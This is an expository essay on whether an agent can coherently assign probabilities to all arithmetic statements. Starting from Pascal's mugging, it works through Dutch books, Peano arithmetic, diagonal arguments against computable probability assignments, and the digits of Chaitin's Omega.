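# Can an agent assign a coherent probability to every statement, including undecidable and uncomputable ones?

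## What does the claim say, and what must one know to judge it?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and it challenges the rule that a rational agent should maximise expected utility. An agent that follows the rule weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. One reply from mathematical logic is that the mugger can make statements that have no proper probability, so the agent cannot calculate an expected utility. Whether this reply is right depends on whether an agent can assign probabilities to every statement of a language that contains arithmetic without contradicting itself, a question that philosophers of probability took up decades before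 the thought experiment.

In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for five dollars. He threatens that, if refused, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. "Outside the Matrix" means in a world that runs ours as a computer simulation.

The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for repeated operations. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows stack the exponents into a tower, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall. We get 3^^^^3 by starting with 3 and replacing the current number with a tower of that many threes, 3^^^3 − 1 times. Even 3^^^3 has far more decimal digits than the known universe has atoms, but a very short program computes it.

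The mugging depends on that gap between the size of a number and the length of its description. Suppose that the agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before it hears the mugger, penalises complicated hypotheses. Yudkowsky has in mind Solomonoff's prior, which weights all computable hypotheses about a stream of observations and favours short programs. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its probability. If the mugger's story needs a program a million bits long, its prior probability is about 2^(−1,000,000), a decimal point followed by about 301,000 zeros. But 3^^4, which is far smaller than 3^^^^3, already has about 3.6 trillion digits, so the probability multiplied by the number of victims is still enormous. Raising the penalty to a billion bits doesn't help the agent, because the mugger can add another arrow, which barely lengthens the description.

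Let p be the amount by which refusing raises the probability that the people die, v the disvalue of one death, and c the value of five dollars. The agent should pay if p × v × 3^^^^3 is greater than c. Yudkowsky argues that p is zero only if the chance that the mugger kills the people because he was paid exactly cancels the chance that he kills them because he wasn't. Any leftover difference, however small, would outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Yudkowsky would still sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money, and he offers no solution. An agent that maximises expected utility cannot dismiss the threat just because it is "very unlikely". It needs a value for p, or at least an assurance that p is below c/(v × 3^^^^3), and it seems to need one for whatever the mugger chooses to say.

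### The reply, premise by premise

The reply from logic is that no such value is available. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The mugger can assert any statement that his language can express. He can claim that a certain computer program will never halt, or that a certain binary digit of Chaitin's Omega is 1. (Omega is the probability that a suitable universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program.)
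2. An agent's probabilities must respect the logical relations between statements. For instance, "A and B" must not be more probable than A.
3. No procedure can make the probabilities respect these relations for all statements.
4. So the probability of "what the mugger says" is ill-defined, and with it the expected value of paying him.

A "statement" here is a sentence in a specified language that is true or false under a given interpretation, so questions and commands are excluded.

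In Yudkowsky's wording, the mugger's threat doesn't depend on whether any program halts, because it mentions only a finite number that a short program computes. But the mugger could instead say that he will kill his simulated people unless program P eventually stops, and then the probability of the deaths depends on the probability that P stops. To make this threat, he needs a language with both arithmetic and a vocabulary for events in the world. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies such languages, which combine arithmetic with a finite stock of empirical predicates. Its problem comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a logic of evidence to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities accessible to whoever has to reason with them. An agent that removed arithmetic from its language to avoid the mugger's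 threat would also lose a good deal of science, so premise 1 is harder to avoid than it looks.

### Coherence and Dutch books

Premise 2 asks for what the literature calls coherence. Take a theory T, that is, a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. An assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to statements is coherent relative to T if it meets two conditions, here in the form that Mercier and colleagues use:

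- if T proves A, then P(A) = 1;
- if T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The other familiar rules follow. A and not-A are incompatible, and "A or not-A" is provable, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. If T refutes A, then T proves not-A, so P(not-A) = 1 and P(A) = 0.

The usual motivation for obeying the rules of probability is about betting. Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, illustrates the link with a weather forecast. Someone who trusts a 37% chance of rain will bet on rain at odds of 30% but not at 40%, and the odds at which they are indifferent are their probability. Now suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to "program P halts" and also 0.6 to "program P never halts". It regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if P halts, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if P never halts. A bookmaker sells it both tickets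 for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not P halts.

A finite set of bets like this, each fair at the agent's own prices but together certain to lose it money, is a Dutch book. An agent that finds "A and B" more likely than A is also open to one. If it prices the ticket on "A and B" at 40 cents and the ticket on A at 30 cents, the bookmaker sells it the first and buys the second from it. The agent starts ten cents down and can never recover them, because whenever "A and B" pays it a dollar, it owes the bookmaker a dollar on A. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, traces the argument from such bets to coherence back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who built the theory of probability as personal degree of belief in the early twentieth century. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on the discussion forum LessWrong,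 treats it as unclear whether Dutch book arguments prove what they are meant to prove.

One important reason for doubt is that a sure loss on a mathematical bet can be recognized only by someone who already knows what follows from the axioms. Suppose the agent asks 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a certain mathematical statement is true, and the statement is a theorem with a long proof. Selling the ticket guarantees the agent a ten-cent loss, because a theorem cannot turn out false. A bookmaker who has the proof would buy the ticket, but one without it would not know which side of the bet to take.

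Yuan's example is the digit of pi in position 10^100. Nobody has the computing power to find it, and most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten. Those probabilities are incoherent, because a finite calculation would establish the digit and such a calculation amounts to a proof. A coherent agent therefore gives probability 1 to the correct digit before it has calculated anything. Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong a standard for anyone who has to work out consequences step by step. In general, an agent that coherently assigns a probability to every statement must be certain of every provable statement, including those that no mathematician will ever prove.

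### Arithmetic, programs and proof

The most important theory here is Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, plus the usual logical vocabulary of "and", "not", "every" and "some". Its axioms are basic facts, such as that different numbers have different successors and that adding zero to a number doesn't change it. It also has a rule of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number.

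These axioms are modest, but they are strong enough to describe any computation, because a number can encode a text, including the step-by-step record of a program's run. The statement "Program P halts" becomes "there is a number that encodes a finished run of P". Many open problems in mathematics take this form. For example, a program can check the even numbers above 2 in order and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and otherwise it runs forever.

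The axioms divide statements of arithmetic into three groups. Provable statements include 2 + 2 = 4 and the claim that a given program halts, if it does, since the record of its run can serve as the proof. Refutable statements include 2 + 2 = 5 and the claim that a program consisting only of the instruction "repeat this line" will halt. The axioms neither prove nor refute the rest, which are called independent.

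Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems provide examples of independent statements, including one about whether a program halts. Let Q be a program that searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, in order of length, and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, Q runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem the axioms cannot prove that it does. They also cannot prove that Q halts if they are true of the natural numbers, as nearly all mathematicians assume, because then they have no false consequences. "Q halts" is therefore independent of the axioms, and coherence relative to Peano arithmetic does not fix its probability. An agent may start with any probability between 0 and 1 and revise it later. Yuan describes an agent that starts with only the axioms of Peano arithmetic and then also comes to believe that they are consistent.

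Whether Q is true has a definite answer, even though the axioms don't settle it. If a program halts, the record of its run proves that it halts. So if "P halts" is independent of the axioms, P does not halt.

### One program and all programs

The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that correctly determines, for any program, whether that program halts. No such algorithm exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. If there were one, H, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. D would loop forever if H predicted that it halts, and halt if H predicted that it never does, so H would be wrong about D. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that it is an infinite class of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case.

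Undecidability is a property of the whole class of programs, not of any single program in it. For any single program, either an algorithm that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "never halts" gives the right answer. Any finite list of programs can also be decided, because some finite table contains all the correct answers. Every algorithm fails on some program in the full class, but the programs it fails on depend on the algorithm. H fails on D, for example, while another algorithm gets D right and fails on a different program.

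This matters for the step from premise 3, which covers every statement the mugger might make, to the conclusion, which covers only the one he does make. That no procedure handles every case does not imply that this case has no probability. A defender of the reply can answer that knowing one of two stupid algorithms is right is little help to an agent that cannot tell which. That is true, but it is ordinary uncertainty, which probabilities are meant to handle. The agent can give 0.9 to "P never halts" and bet accordingly, but it cannot have a method that assigns a number to every statement and guarantees that all the numbers are coherent. The reply therefore needs a further premise, that incoherence somewhere in the system undermines the probability the agent needs here, and an argument for that premise.

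### What the mugger says and whether it is true

Part of the argument's appeal comes from confusing the probability that the mugger utters a given sentence with the probability that the sentence is true.

It is easy to assign coherent probabilities to what the mugger might say. There are infinitely many possible utterances, but each is a finite string of symbols. With an alphabet of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), give each string of n symbols the probability 1/54^n. There are 27^n strings of length n, so together they get 1/2^n, and the sum over all lengths is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Each of these probabilities is easy to compute. The distribution is a terrible forecast of what muggers say, but it is coherent. Logic hardly constrains it, because the events "his whole speech is this string" and "his whole speech is that string" exclude each other, whatever the strings mean.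 The agent can coherently assign probability 0.03 to his saying "P halts" and 0.01 to his saying "P never halts", but the probabilities it assigns to these two sentences being true must add up to 1.

So the range of things the mugger can say is no obstacle. The difficulty is that the expected value of paying depends on the probability that his threat is genuine, given that he has made it. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post held that the threat counts as some evidence for itself, since people keep their word more often than they would by chance. Another replied that a man who opens with an outrageous lie for profit no longer deserves that presumption. They disagreed about whether making the threat is evidence that it is true, and an agent would still have to settle that even if it knew the exact probability of everything the mugger might say.

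### Four meanings of "ill-defined"

The word "ill-defined" in the conclusion can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs widely:

1. No coherent assignment of probabilities to all statements exists.
2. A coherent assignment exists, but no formula of the language defines it.
3. Some formula defines a coherent assignment, but no algorithm computes it.
4. The probabilities are available, but the expected utility has no value.

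Coherent assignments exist for Peano arithmetic, so the reply cannot argue that the agent faces a demand nothing could satisfy. Yuan states a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, about models, the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. The coherent assignments are exactly those one gets by spreading probability over models and giving each statement the probability that it is true in a model picked at random. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has a model, and an agent could in principle put all its probability on that one.

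Whether a formula of arithmetic can specify the probabilities depends on what is required of them. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula can do so if every truth of arithmetic must get probability 1, whether or not the axioms prove it. Under the weaker requirement of coherence relative to Peano arithmetic, they construct assignments that are arithmetically definable, meaning that some formula of arithmetic specifies them. These assignments are also limit computable, which means that an algorithm can produce successive guesses that converge on each probability, though without establishing when they are close. They are not computable in the ordinary sense, which would require an algorithm that always finishes and gives each probability to any requested precision.

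Sources differ on how much that last shortfall matters. Mercier and colleagues judge that for finite reasoners a probability available only in the limit is as useless as one that no formula defines. Matolcsi is not troubled that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, since he thinks it could still give probabilities a philosophical grounding. He does think that probabilities stop being useful for some exotic questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, but for reasons to do with what the bets would mean and how to choose a prior. The two judgements are compatible, because a standard can be correct and still be out of reach, but they have different implications for the reply. If p is a definite number that no algorithm computes, then p × v × 3^^^^3 is a definite number too, and it either exceeds the value of five dollars or does not. The expected value of paying is then defined, but unknown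 and perhaps unknowable. Justifying a refusal from there requires the further premise that a rational agent is bound only by probabilities it can compute, which is a claim about rationality that no theorem about algorithms contains.

The last meaning has a different source. Let outcome number n have probability 1/2^n, and let the utilities be 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on. Each probability is simple to compute and the whole assignment is coherent. But the products of probability and utility are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, and their running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so there is no expected utility. LessWrong's reference entry on Pascal's mugging reports a general result of this sort by Peter de Blanc. If an agent gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis, and its utilities are all finite but grow without limit over certain inputs, then the expected utility of any outcome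 is undefined. This is the conclusion the reply was meant to establish, but the problem comes from the unbounded utilities and would arise even if the mugger never mentioned a halting program or a digit of Omega.

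## Can an algorithm give a sensible probability to every claim that a program halts?

The third premise of the reply to the mugger was that no procedure can make the probabilities respect the logical relations between all statements. That premise is true, and we can prove it using only statements of the form "program q halts". For any algorithm that gives each of these a probability, there is a program about which it is badly wrong. Peano arithmetic settles whether that program halts, so the failure doesn't come from unprovable truths. (Here and below, assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent.)

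### The diagonal program

The algorithm, P, takes the text of a program q and a margin of error, and returns a fraction within that margin of the probability that q halts.

With approximations alone, we cannot always tell whether a probability is above or below 1/2. If it is exactly 1/2, no approximation can rule out that it is slightly more or slightly less. The proof avoids this problem by testing two overlapping claims in parallel, "above 1/3" and "below 2/3". Every number satisfies at least one of them, and a close enough approximation confirms it.

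Now write a program d that does the following:

1. Get a copy of d's own text.
2. Run P on that text with margin 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on.
3. After each answer, check whether it guarantees a probability above 1/3. If so, loop forever.
4. If not, check whether it guarantees a probability below 2/3. If so, halt.

One of the checks succeeds by the time the margin reaches 1/8. At that margin, an answer of 1/2 or more means the probability is at least 3/8, which is above 1/3, and an answer below 1/2 means it is below 5/8, which is below 2/3.

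If "above 1/3" succeeds first, d loops forever, and P has given more than 1/3 to the false statement that d halts. Peano arithmetic can prove that this statement is false, because the run up to the loop is a finite calculation, and induction shows that d is still on the same line after any number of further steps. The coherent probability is therefore 0.

Suppose instead that "below 2/3" succeeds first. Then d halts, so P has given a true statement a probability below 2/3. Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that halts (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016, *Inductive Coherence*), so the coherent probability that d halts is 1. Either way, P is wrong by more than 1/3.

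A simple P returns 0.5 for every program. With margin 1/2, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and with margin 1/4, anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, so neither check succeeds. With margin 1/8, the range is 0.375 to 0.625, which passes both checks, but d checks "above 1/3" first and so loops forever. The correct probability that d halts is therefore 0, and P's error is 0.5. If P returned 0.1 for every program, the probability would be at most 0.6 with margin 1/2, so d would halt and the error would be 0.9.

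Suppose that, instead of returning a constant, P runs q for a million steps, returns 1 if q halts in that time, and returns 0.5 otherwise. When d runs P on d's own text, P simulates a million steps of d. But d spends at least its first million steps running P, so the simulation ends before the simulated d gets an answer from P. P returns 0.5, and the real d loops forever. Raising the limit to a trillion steps doesn't help, because d then spends at least a trillion steps running P. Adding a rule to P that gives the right answer for d doesn't help either, because the result is a new algorithm P′, and we can write a new program d′ that runs P′ instead of P.

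The same construction works with thresholds as close to 1/2 as we like. With 0.49 and 0.51 in place of 1/3 and 2/3, for example, it produces an error of more than 0.49. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so no algorithm can guarantee a better bound on its worst error over the statements that Peano arithmetic settles.

### How d refers to itself

Step 1 relies on the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938. It shows that a program can obtain its own code, even though a text that contained a full copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, uses the theorem in an argument much like the one about the halting problem in the previous section.

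The trick is for the program to reconstruct its text rather than contain it. The notes *Recursion Theorem* describe a machine with two parts, one that holds a quoted text and one that writes the quoted text out twice, once with quotation marks and once without. An English version is:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

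Following this instruction produces a copy of the instruction. A program can do the same and then keep running, so d rebuilds its own text and passes it to P. "d halts" is an ordinary statement of arithmetic, and the construction involves no paradox.

### Separating the provable from the refutable

The proof requires P to give every theorem a probability of at least 2/3, not exactly 1, and every refutable statement a probability of at most 1/3, not exactly 0. It doesn't restrict the probabilities P gives to independent statements.

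The general result behind this is that the provable and refutable statements of Peano arithmetic are computably inseparable, meaning that no algorithm that always answers can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may say either to the rest. A computable P that kept theorems at or above 2/3 and refutable statements at or below 1/3 would give us such an algorithm. We would compute each probability to within 1/8 and say "yes" if the result was at least 1/2. Every theorem would score at least 2/3 − 1/8, about 0.54, and every refutable statement at most 1/3 + 1/8, about 0.46.

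*Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) describes a stronger property that Peano arithmetic also has. Suppose one program generates a list containing all the provable statements, another generates a list containing all the refutable ones, and no statement is on both lists. A single computable function takes any such pair of programs and returns a statement that is on neither list.

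The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a version without probabilities in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. In his Consistent Guessing Problem, the guesser must predict whether a program will accept or reject. If the program never finishes, either guess is fine, but the guesser must always answer. Aaronson's proof that no algorithm can do this is essentially the same as one in Kleene's 1967 textbook.

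Consistent guessing is strictly easier than solving the halting problem. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no program can reliably solve the halting problem even with the help of a consistent guesser. The difference matters because a defender of computable probabilities can fairly say that an uncertain agent doesn't have to solve the halting problem. But no algorithm can achieve even rough accuracy on the settled cases, which is an easier task.

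Changing the axioms doesn't help much. *On Rosser theories* (2024) shows that both Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, have this kind of inseparability. So does a much weaker theory called R, which has little more than facts about particular numbers. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) traces that result to the logician Raymond Smullyan's work in 1958.

None of these arguments uses the rule that the probabilities of incompatible statements add, so an agent gains nothing by loosening it. An agent can keep that rule and still compute all its probabilities if they don't have to respect arithmetic. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) mentions a proposal by the philosopher Daniel Garber that keeps only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Such an agent could treat all statements without these connectives as independent, give each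 a probability of 1/2, and work out the rest from truth tables. Its probabilities would follow the addition rule, but it would give 2 + 2 = 5 a probability of 1/2.

Mercier and colleagues do use additivity in their own proof that no coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic is computable, and this lets them also rule out procedures that produce only ever-rising lower bounds on each probability. Without additivity, a simple procedure of this kind starts every statement at 0 and raises it to 1 if a proof is found. With additivity, a lower bound on the probability of "not A" also gives an upper bound on the probability of A, so lower bounds on every statement would be enough to compute every probability.

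### What the bookmaker does

At P = 0.5, the agent regards 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if d halts. A bookmaker sells the agent a thousand of these tickets for $500, then shows it the proof that d never halts and keeps the money. If P had returned 0.1, d would have halted, and the bookmaker would have bought a thousand tickets from the agent for $100 and collected $1,000, so the agent would have lost $900. The loss on each ticket is the difference between the agent's price and the correct one, which for d is always more than a third of a dollar. Seidenfeld and colleagues propose the same difference as a measure of how incoherent a single price on a mathematical constant is.

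The bookmaker could write d himself if he had the text of P, but he can also win without it. He goes through the proofs of Peano arithmetic in order of length and asks for the agent's price on each statement they prove or refute. He stops when he finds a theorem priced below 2/3 or a refutable statement priced above 1/3. Inseparability guarantees that such a statement exists, and he reaches every proof eventually, so the search ends. This works against any computable prices, though the search may take a long time.

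The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that if a "sure" loss must be foreseeable, an agent that bets against an unproved theorem is not open to a Dutch book. The bookmaker's search partly answers this objection, because he finds a proof before he trades. But nobody can say in advance how long every such search will take. If an agent checks all proofs of up to a million symbols before quoting a price, a bookmaker who checks no further cannot exploit it on any single ticket.

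The argument also assumes that the agent's prices stay fixed. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that revises its prices daily, and these prices converge to coherent values. This is possible because coherent values exist, even though no algorithm computes them.

### One half for every unsettled statement

An obvious approach has two problems. It assigns probability 1 to what the axioms prove, 0 to what they refute, and 1/2 to everything else as an admission of ignorance.

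First, no algorithm can follow the rule, because it would have to recognise which statements are unsettled. The post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains why that is impossible. Suppose a device could tell whether Peano arithmetic proves any given statement, and we gave it "program T halts". If the statement is provable, T halts, since the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true of the natural numbers. If it isn't provable, T runs forever, since a finished run would supply a proof. The device would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

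Second, the probabilities would be incoherent even if we could obtain them. Let A be "Q never halts", where Q is the program from the previous section that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction. Let B be the claim that a similar program, which searches Peano arithmetic plus A for a contradiction, never halts. By Gödel's second theorem, A doesn't follow from the axioms, and B doesn't follow even after we add A. So A, "A and B" and "A and not B" are all unsettled, and all three get probability 1/2. The last two exclude each other, and one of them is true exactly when A is. A bookmaker can therefore sell the agent a ticket on each of them for a total of a dollar and buy a ticket on A from it for 50 cents. The agent owes on the third ticket whatever it wins on the other two, so it loses 50 cents.

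A different rule comes close to the proposal and is computable. If the shortest proof that settles a statement has n symbols, the rule assigns the statement probability 1/2 + 1/2^n when the proof establishes it and 1/2 − 1/2^n when the proof refutes it. Independent statements get exactly 1/2. We can compute the probability to within 1/2^k by searching only proofs of up to k symbols, because a longer proof would shift it from 1/2 by less than 1/2^k.

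This puts every theorem above 1/2 and every refutable statement below it. That is consistent with inseparability because the differences from 1/2 get arbitrarily small as proofs get longer. A theorem whose shortest proof has 100 symbols gets a probability that differs from 1/2 only in the 31st decimal place, so the bookmaker still makes almost 50 cents on each such theorem. To tell a theorem with a very long proof from an independent statement, we would have to know how many decimal places to compute, and no algorithm can compute that number for every statement.

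### An agent that sometimes never answers

The proof assumed that P always responds. An agent could instead search for a proof that q halts and a proof that it never halts, announce 1 if it finds the first or 0 if it finds the second, and otherwise keep searching. Every number it announces is correct, so no bookmaker can exploit it.

If we build d from this agent, d never halts, because it waits for an answer the agent never gives. If the agent found a proof that d never halts, it would announce 0 and d would halt. Peano arithmetic would then prove both that d halts and that it never halts. If the agent found a proof that d halts, it would announce 1 and d would loop forever, which leads to the same contradiction. So the agent finds neither proof, "d halts" is independent of Peano arithmetic, and the agent assigns it no probability.

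In a comment under Aaronson's post, Amit Sahai uses a machine of this kind to prove that no consistent theory of the relevant sort settles everything. The machine searches for a proof that it halts or that it doesn't, then does the opposite of what the proof shows. Any agent that gets every settled statement right must therefore stay silent on some statements. Cheng's computable function finds such a statement for any given agent of this sort. We could safely let the agent answer that statement either way, since it is independent, but the function would then find another one.

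An algorithm that sometimes gives no answer is also awkward for an agent that has to act. The agent can't tell whether an answer is coming, so if it must decide by noon, it needs a rule for what to do if it has no probability by then. If the rule is to use 0.5, the agent always answers, and the original d defeats it.

It could instead openly decline to bet, which always avoids a sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss a more graded option, in which the agent names a maximum price for buying a ticket and a higher minimum price for selling one, and prefers not to trade in between. An agent that sets these prices to 0 and 1 whenever a short search finds no proof is computable and never loses money.

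The agent cannot narrow all of these gaps if its two prices are always fractions and the correct value of a settled statement always lies between them or equals one of them. Every theorem then has a selling price of 1, and every refutable statement has a buying price of 0. If the agent never quoted 0 and 1 for the same statement, we could separate theorems from refutable statements by checking whether the selling price was 1. Inseparability rules this out, so the agent has to quote 0 and 1 for some statements, which amounts to having no opinion on them.

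### A probability for one program

As with the halting problem, the program that defeats an algorithm depends on the algorithm. For example, the diagonal program d for P = 0.5 loops forever. Another algorithm that runs d long enough to recognise the repeating line will give "d halts" the correct probability of 0.

An agent that isn't committed to P can do this itself by running d, which reaches its loop or halts soon after P has returned at most three approximations. So if a mugger makes his threat depend on whether d halts, the agent can calculate the answer. The mugger also needs to know the agent's algorithm or spend a very long time searching proofs.

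Suppose he instead picks the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The agent can reasonably be confident that it never halts, since mathematicians have checked a great many even numbers without finding an exception. If Peano arithmetic settles the question, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is incoherent, as with the remote digit of pi. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that rational degrees of belief should generally reflect a person's evidence, so if someone has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth, it may be more reasonable for them to assign it 0.5, or to have no particular degree of confidence in it, than to assign it 1.

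The encyclopedia also considers someone who must name a price on a statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but doesn't know which. At 0.5 she is certain to lose 50 cents to a bookmaker who knows the answer. If she instead tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, she loses nothing half the time and a dollar the other half, so her average loss is also 50 cents.

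## What probability should a digit of Chaitin's Omega get?

The bookmaker in the previous section made money from statements that Peano arithmetic settles and to which the agent had assigned bad probabilities. He has far fewer opportunities to do this with the digits of Chaitin's Omega, because a theory whose theorems are true settles only finitely many of them. Omega therefore suits a mugger who wants to make a claim the agent cannot check. For the same reason, 1/2 is a much better probability for a digit than it was for "d halts".

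### Adding up the halting programs

Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, introduces the number with a thought experiment. A universal machine, which can run the programs of every other machine, reads its own program one bit at a time, and we flip a coin for each bit it needs. Omega is the probability that the machine eventually halts. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 1/2^n, so

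Omega = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. If the programs 10 and 110 halt, for example, they contribute 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

For the sum to be a probability, the machine must be prefix-free, meaning that no halting program is the beginning of another. Otherwise the sum counts some sequences of flips twice. For example, if 0, 1 and 00 all halted, they would contribute 5/4 to the sum. A programming language can meet the condition by ending every program with a marker that appears nowhere else.

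Salehi (2023), in a part of *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* co-authored with Manizheh Jalilvand and Behzad Nikzad, argues that even then Omega is not the probability that a random program halts. Suppose we draw lots to decide whether to toss a coin once or twice, and we want the chance of getting either a single tail or two heads. The formula for Omega would give 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. But if each of the two one-toss results has probability p and each of the four two-toss results has probability q, then 2p + 4q = 1, and this chance is p + q, which is at most 1/2. The paper proves that, likewise, if all strings of the same length are equally likely, the probability of drawing a halting program is always less than Omega.

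On the standard reading, we toss the coin forever, rather than a fixed number of times, and ask whether some opening stretch of the sequence is a halting program. Half of all sequences begin with a tail and a quarter begin with two heads, so the answer in the example is 3/4 after all. Robert Solovay's *A Version of Ω for which ZFC can not Predict a Single Bit* (1999) already interprets the sum this way, and Salehi and his co-authors accept that Omega is a probability in this sense. Their criticism is a fair objection to some popular descriptions, including Chaitin's own image of picking a program out of a bag, but it doesn't affect Omega or its digits.

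We can approximate Omega from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p halts. The total converges to Omega, but we can't tell in general how close it is, because a program that has run for a million years may still halt.

The digits also depend on the machine. Given a universal machine V, we can build another that halts immediately on the program 1 and, on any program consisting of 0 followed by a string s, does what V does on s. Its Omega is 1/2 plus half of V's, so its first binary digit is 1. If we instead make the new machine loop forever on every program that begins with 1, its Omega is half of V's, and the first digit is 0. Both new machines are universal, so "the first digit of Omega is 1" has no truth value until we specify the machine.

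### What the first n digits would settle

Suppose an oracle tells us that the first three binary digits of Omega are 011, which puts Omega between 3/8 and 1/2. We run all programs in parallel until the running total reaches 3/8. It must get there, because Omega is irrational and so strictly greater than 3/8. After that, every program of up to three bits that is still running will run forever, because halting would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to at least 1/2, and then the first digit would be 1.

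In the same way, the first n digits would determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. Barmpalias reports a calculation that, for one particular machine, the first 7,780 digits contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. Extracting the answer would be hopeless in practice, because the time required grows faster than any computable function of n.

There are about 2^(n+1) strings of up to n bits, so the first n digits of Omega are a compressed record of which ones halt. They can't be compressed much further. If a program much shorter than n bits printed these digits, we could add a fixed number of bits to make a program that finds every halting program of up to n bits, collects their outputs, and prints some text that is not among them. But the new program would also have fewer than n bits, so its output would have to be in the collection, a contradiction.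 The shortest program for the first n digits therefore has at least n − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the machine. A number with this property is called algorithmically random, and Tadaki notes in *Chaitin's halting probability Ω and halting problems* that Chaitin proved Omega to be random this way.

This limits what a theory can prove. A program that contains the axioms of set theory (ZFC) can list ZFC's theorems and pick out those that give a digit of Omega. If ZFC settled every digit, the program could print the first trillion, even though it would contain only the axioms, some fixed instructions and a few dozen bits to specify "a trillion". Chaitin proved the stronger result that a theory settles only finitely many digits, even scattered ones, if everything it proves about arithmetic is true. For a machine that Chaitin programmed, Solovay quotes a bound under which a theory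 T settles at most H(T) + 15,328 digits, where H(T) is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates T's theorems about arithmetic.

### The digits that are known

Calude, Dinneen and Shu (*Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, 2002) set out to compute the first digits of Omega for a simple machine whose programs are written in 7-bit characters. They ran every program of up to 84 bits for at most 100 steps and proved that those still running would never halt. The shortest program that halts is a single character, the halt instruction, which adds 1/2^7 to Omega. Of the 84-bit programs, 2,559,837 halt.

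Solving the halting problem up to 84 bits did not give them 84 digits, because longer programs also contribute to the sum, and there are a great many of them. They showed that these programs add less than 1/2^68 in total. Digits 65 to 68 of their running total were 0111, which a small addition could turn into 1000, so only the first 64 digits were certain:

0000001000000100000110001000011010001111110010111011101000010000

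Strictly speaking, these are not digits of an Omega. An Omega requires a universal machine, which can simulate any other prefix-free machine with programs that are longer by at most a constant. The paper claims that its machine does this, but MathWorld's entry *Chaitin's Constant* points out that it doesn't. Each bit of data takes up a 7-bit character, so the extra length grows with the data. The proof of randomness above relies on a fixed limit on that extra length.

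Calude and Dinneen, in *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers*, used a machine that does meet the requirement. They found 40 digits when it reads its data one bit at a time and 43 when it reads four bits at a time. The two sequences agree for the first 31 digits, but the 32nd is 0 in the first sequence and 1 in the second. They identified programs that never halt partly by hand, so they also checked that the 43 digits would not change if up to 5% of their counts for the longer programs were wrong.

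### A machine whose digits set theory cannot settle

Solovay built a universal machine U for which ZFC cannot prove the value of any digit of Omega. Given a program 0s, U does what an ordinary universal machine V does with s. Given a program 1t, U searches the theorems of ZFC for one of the form "digit n of U's Omega is k". (The recursion theorem lets U refer to itself, as it did for the diagonal program d.) If U finds one and t has n − 1 bits, U treats t as a guess at the digits before the nth. It then computes the running total for its own Omega, and halts if the total ever enters the range of numbers whose digits begin with t followed by k.

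That range is 1/2^n wide. The program 1t has n bits, so when it halts, it adds 1/2^n to Omega and pushes it out of the range. If t is the correct guess, the theorem is now false. So if everything ZFC proves about these digits is true, it proves nothing about them, and U's search never succeeds.

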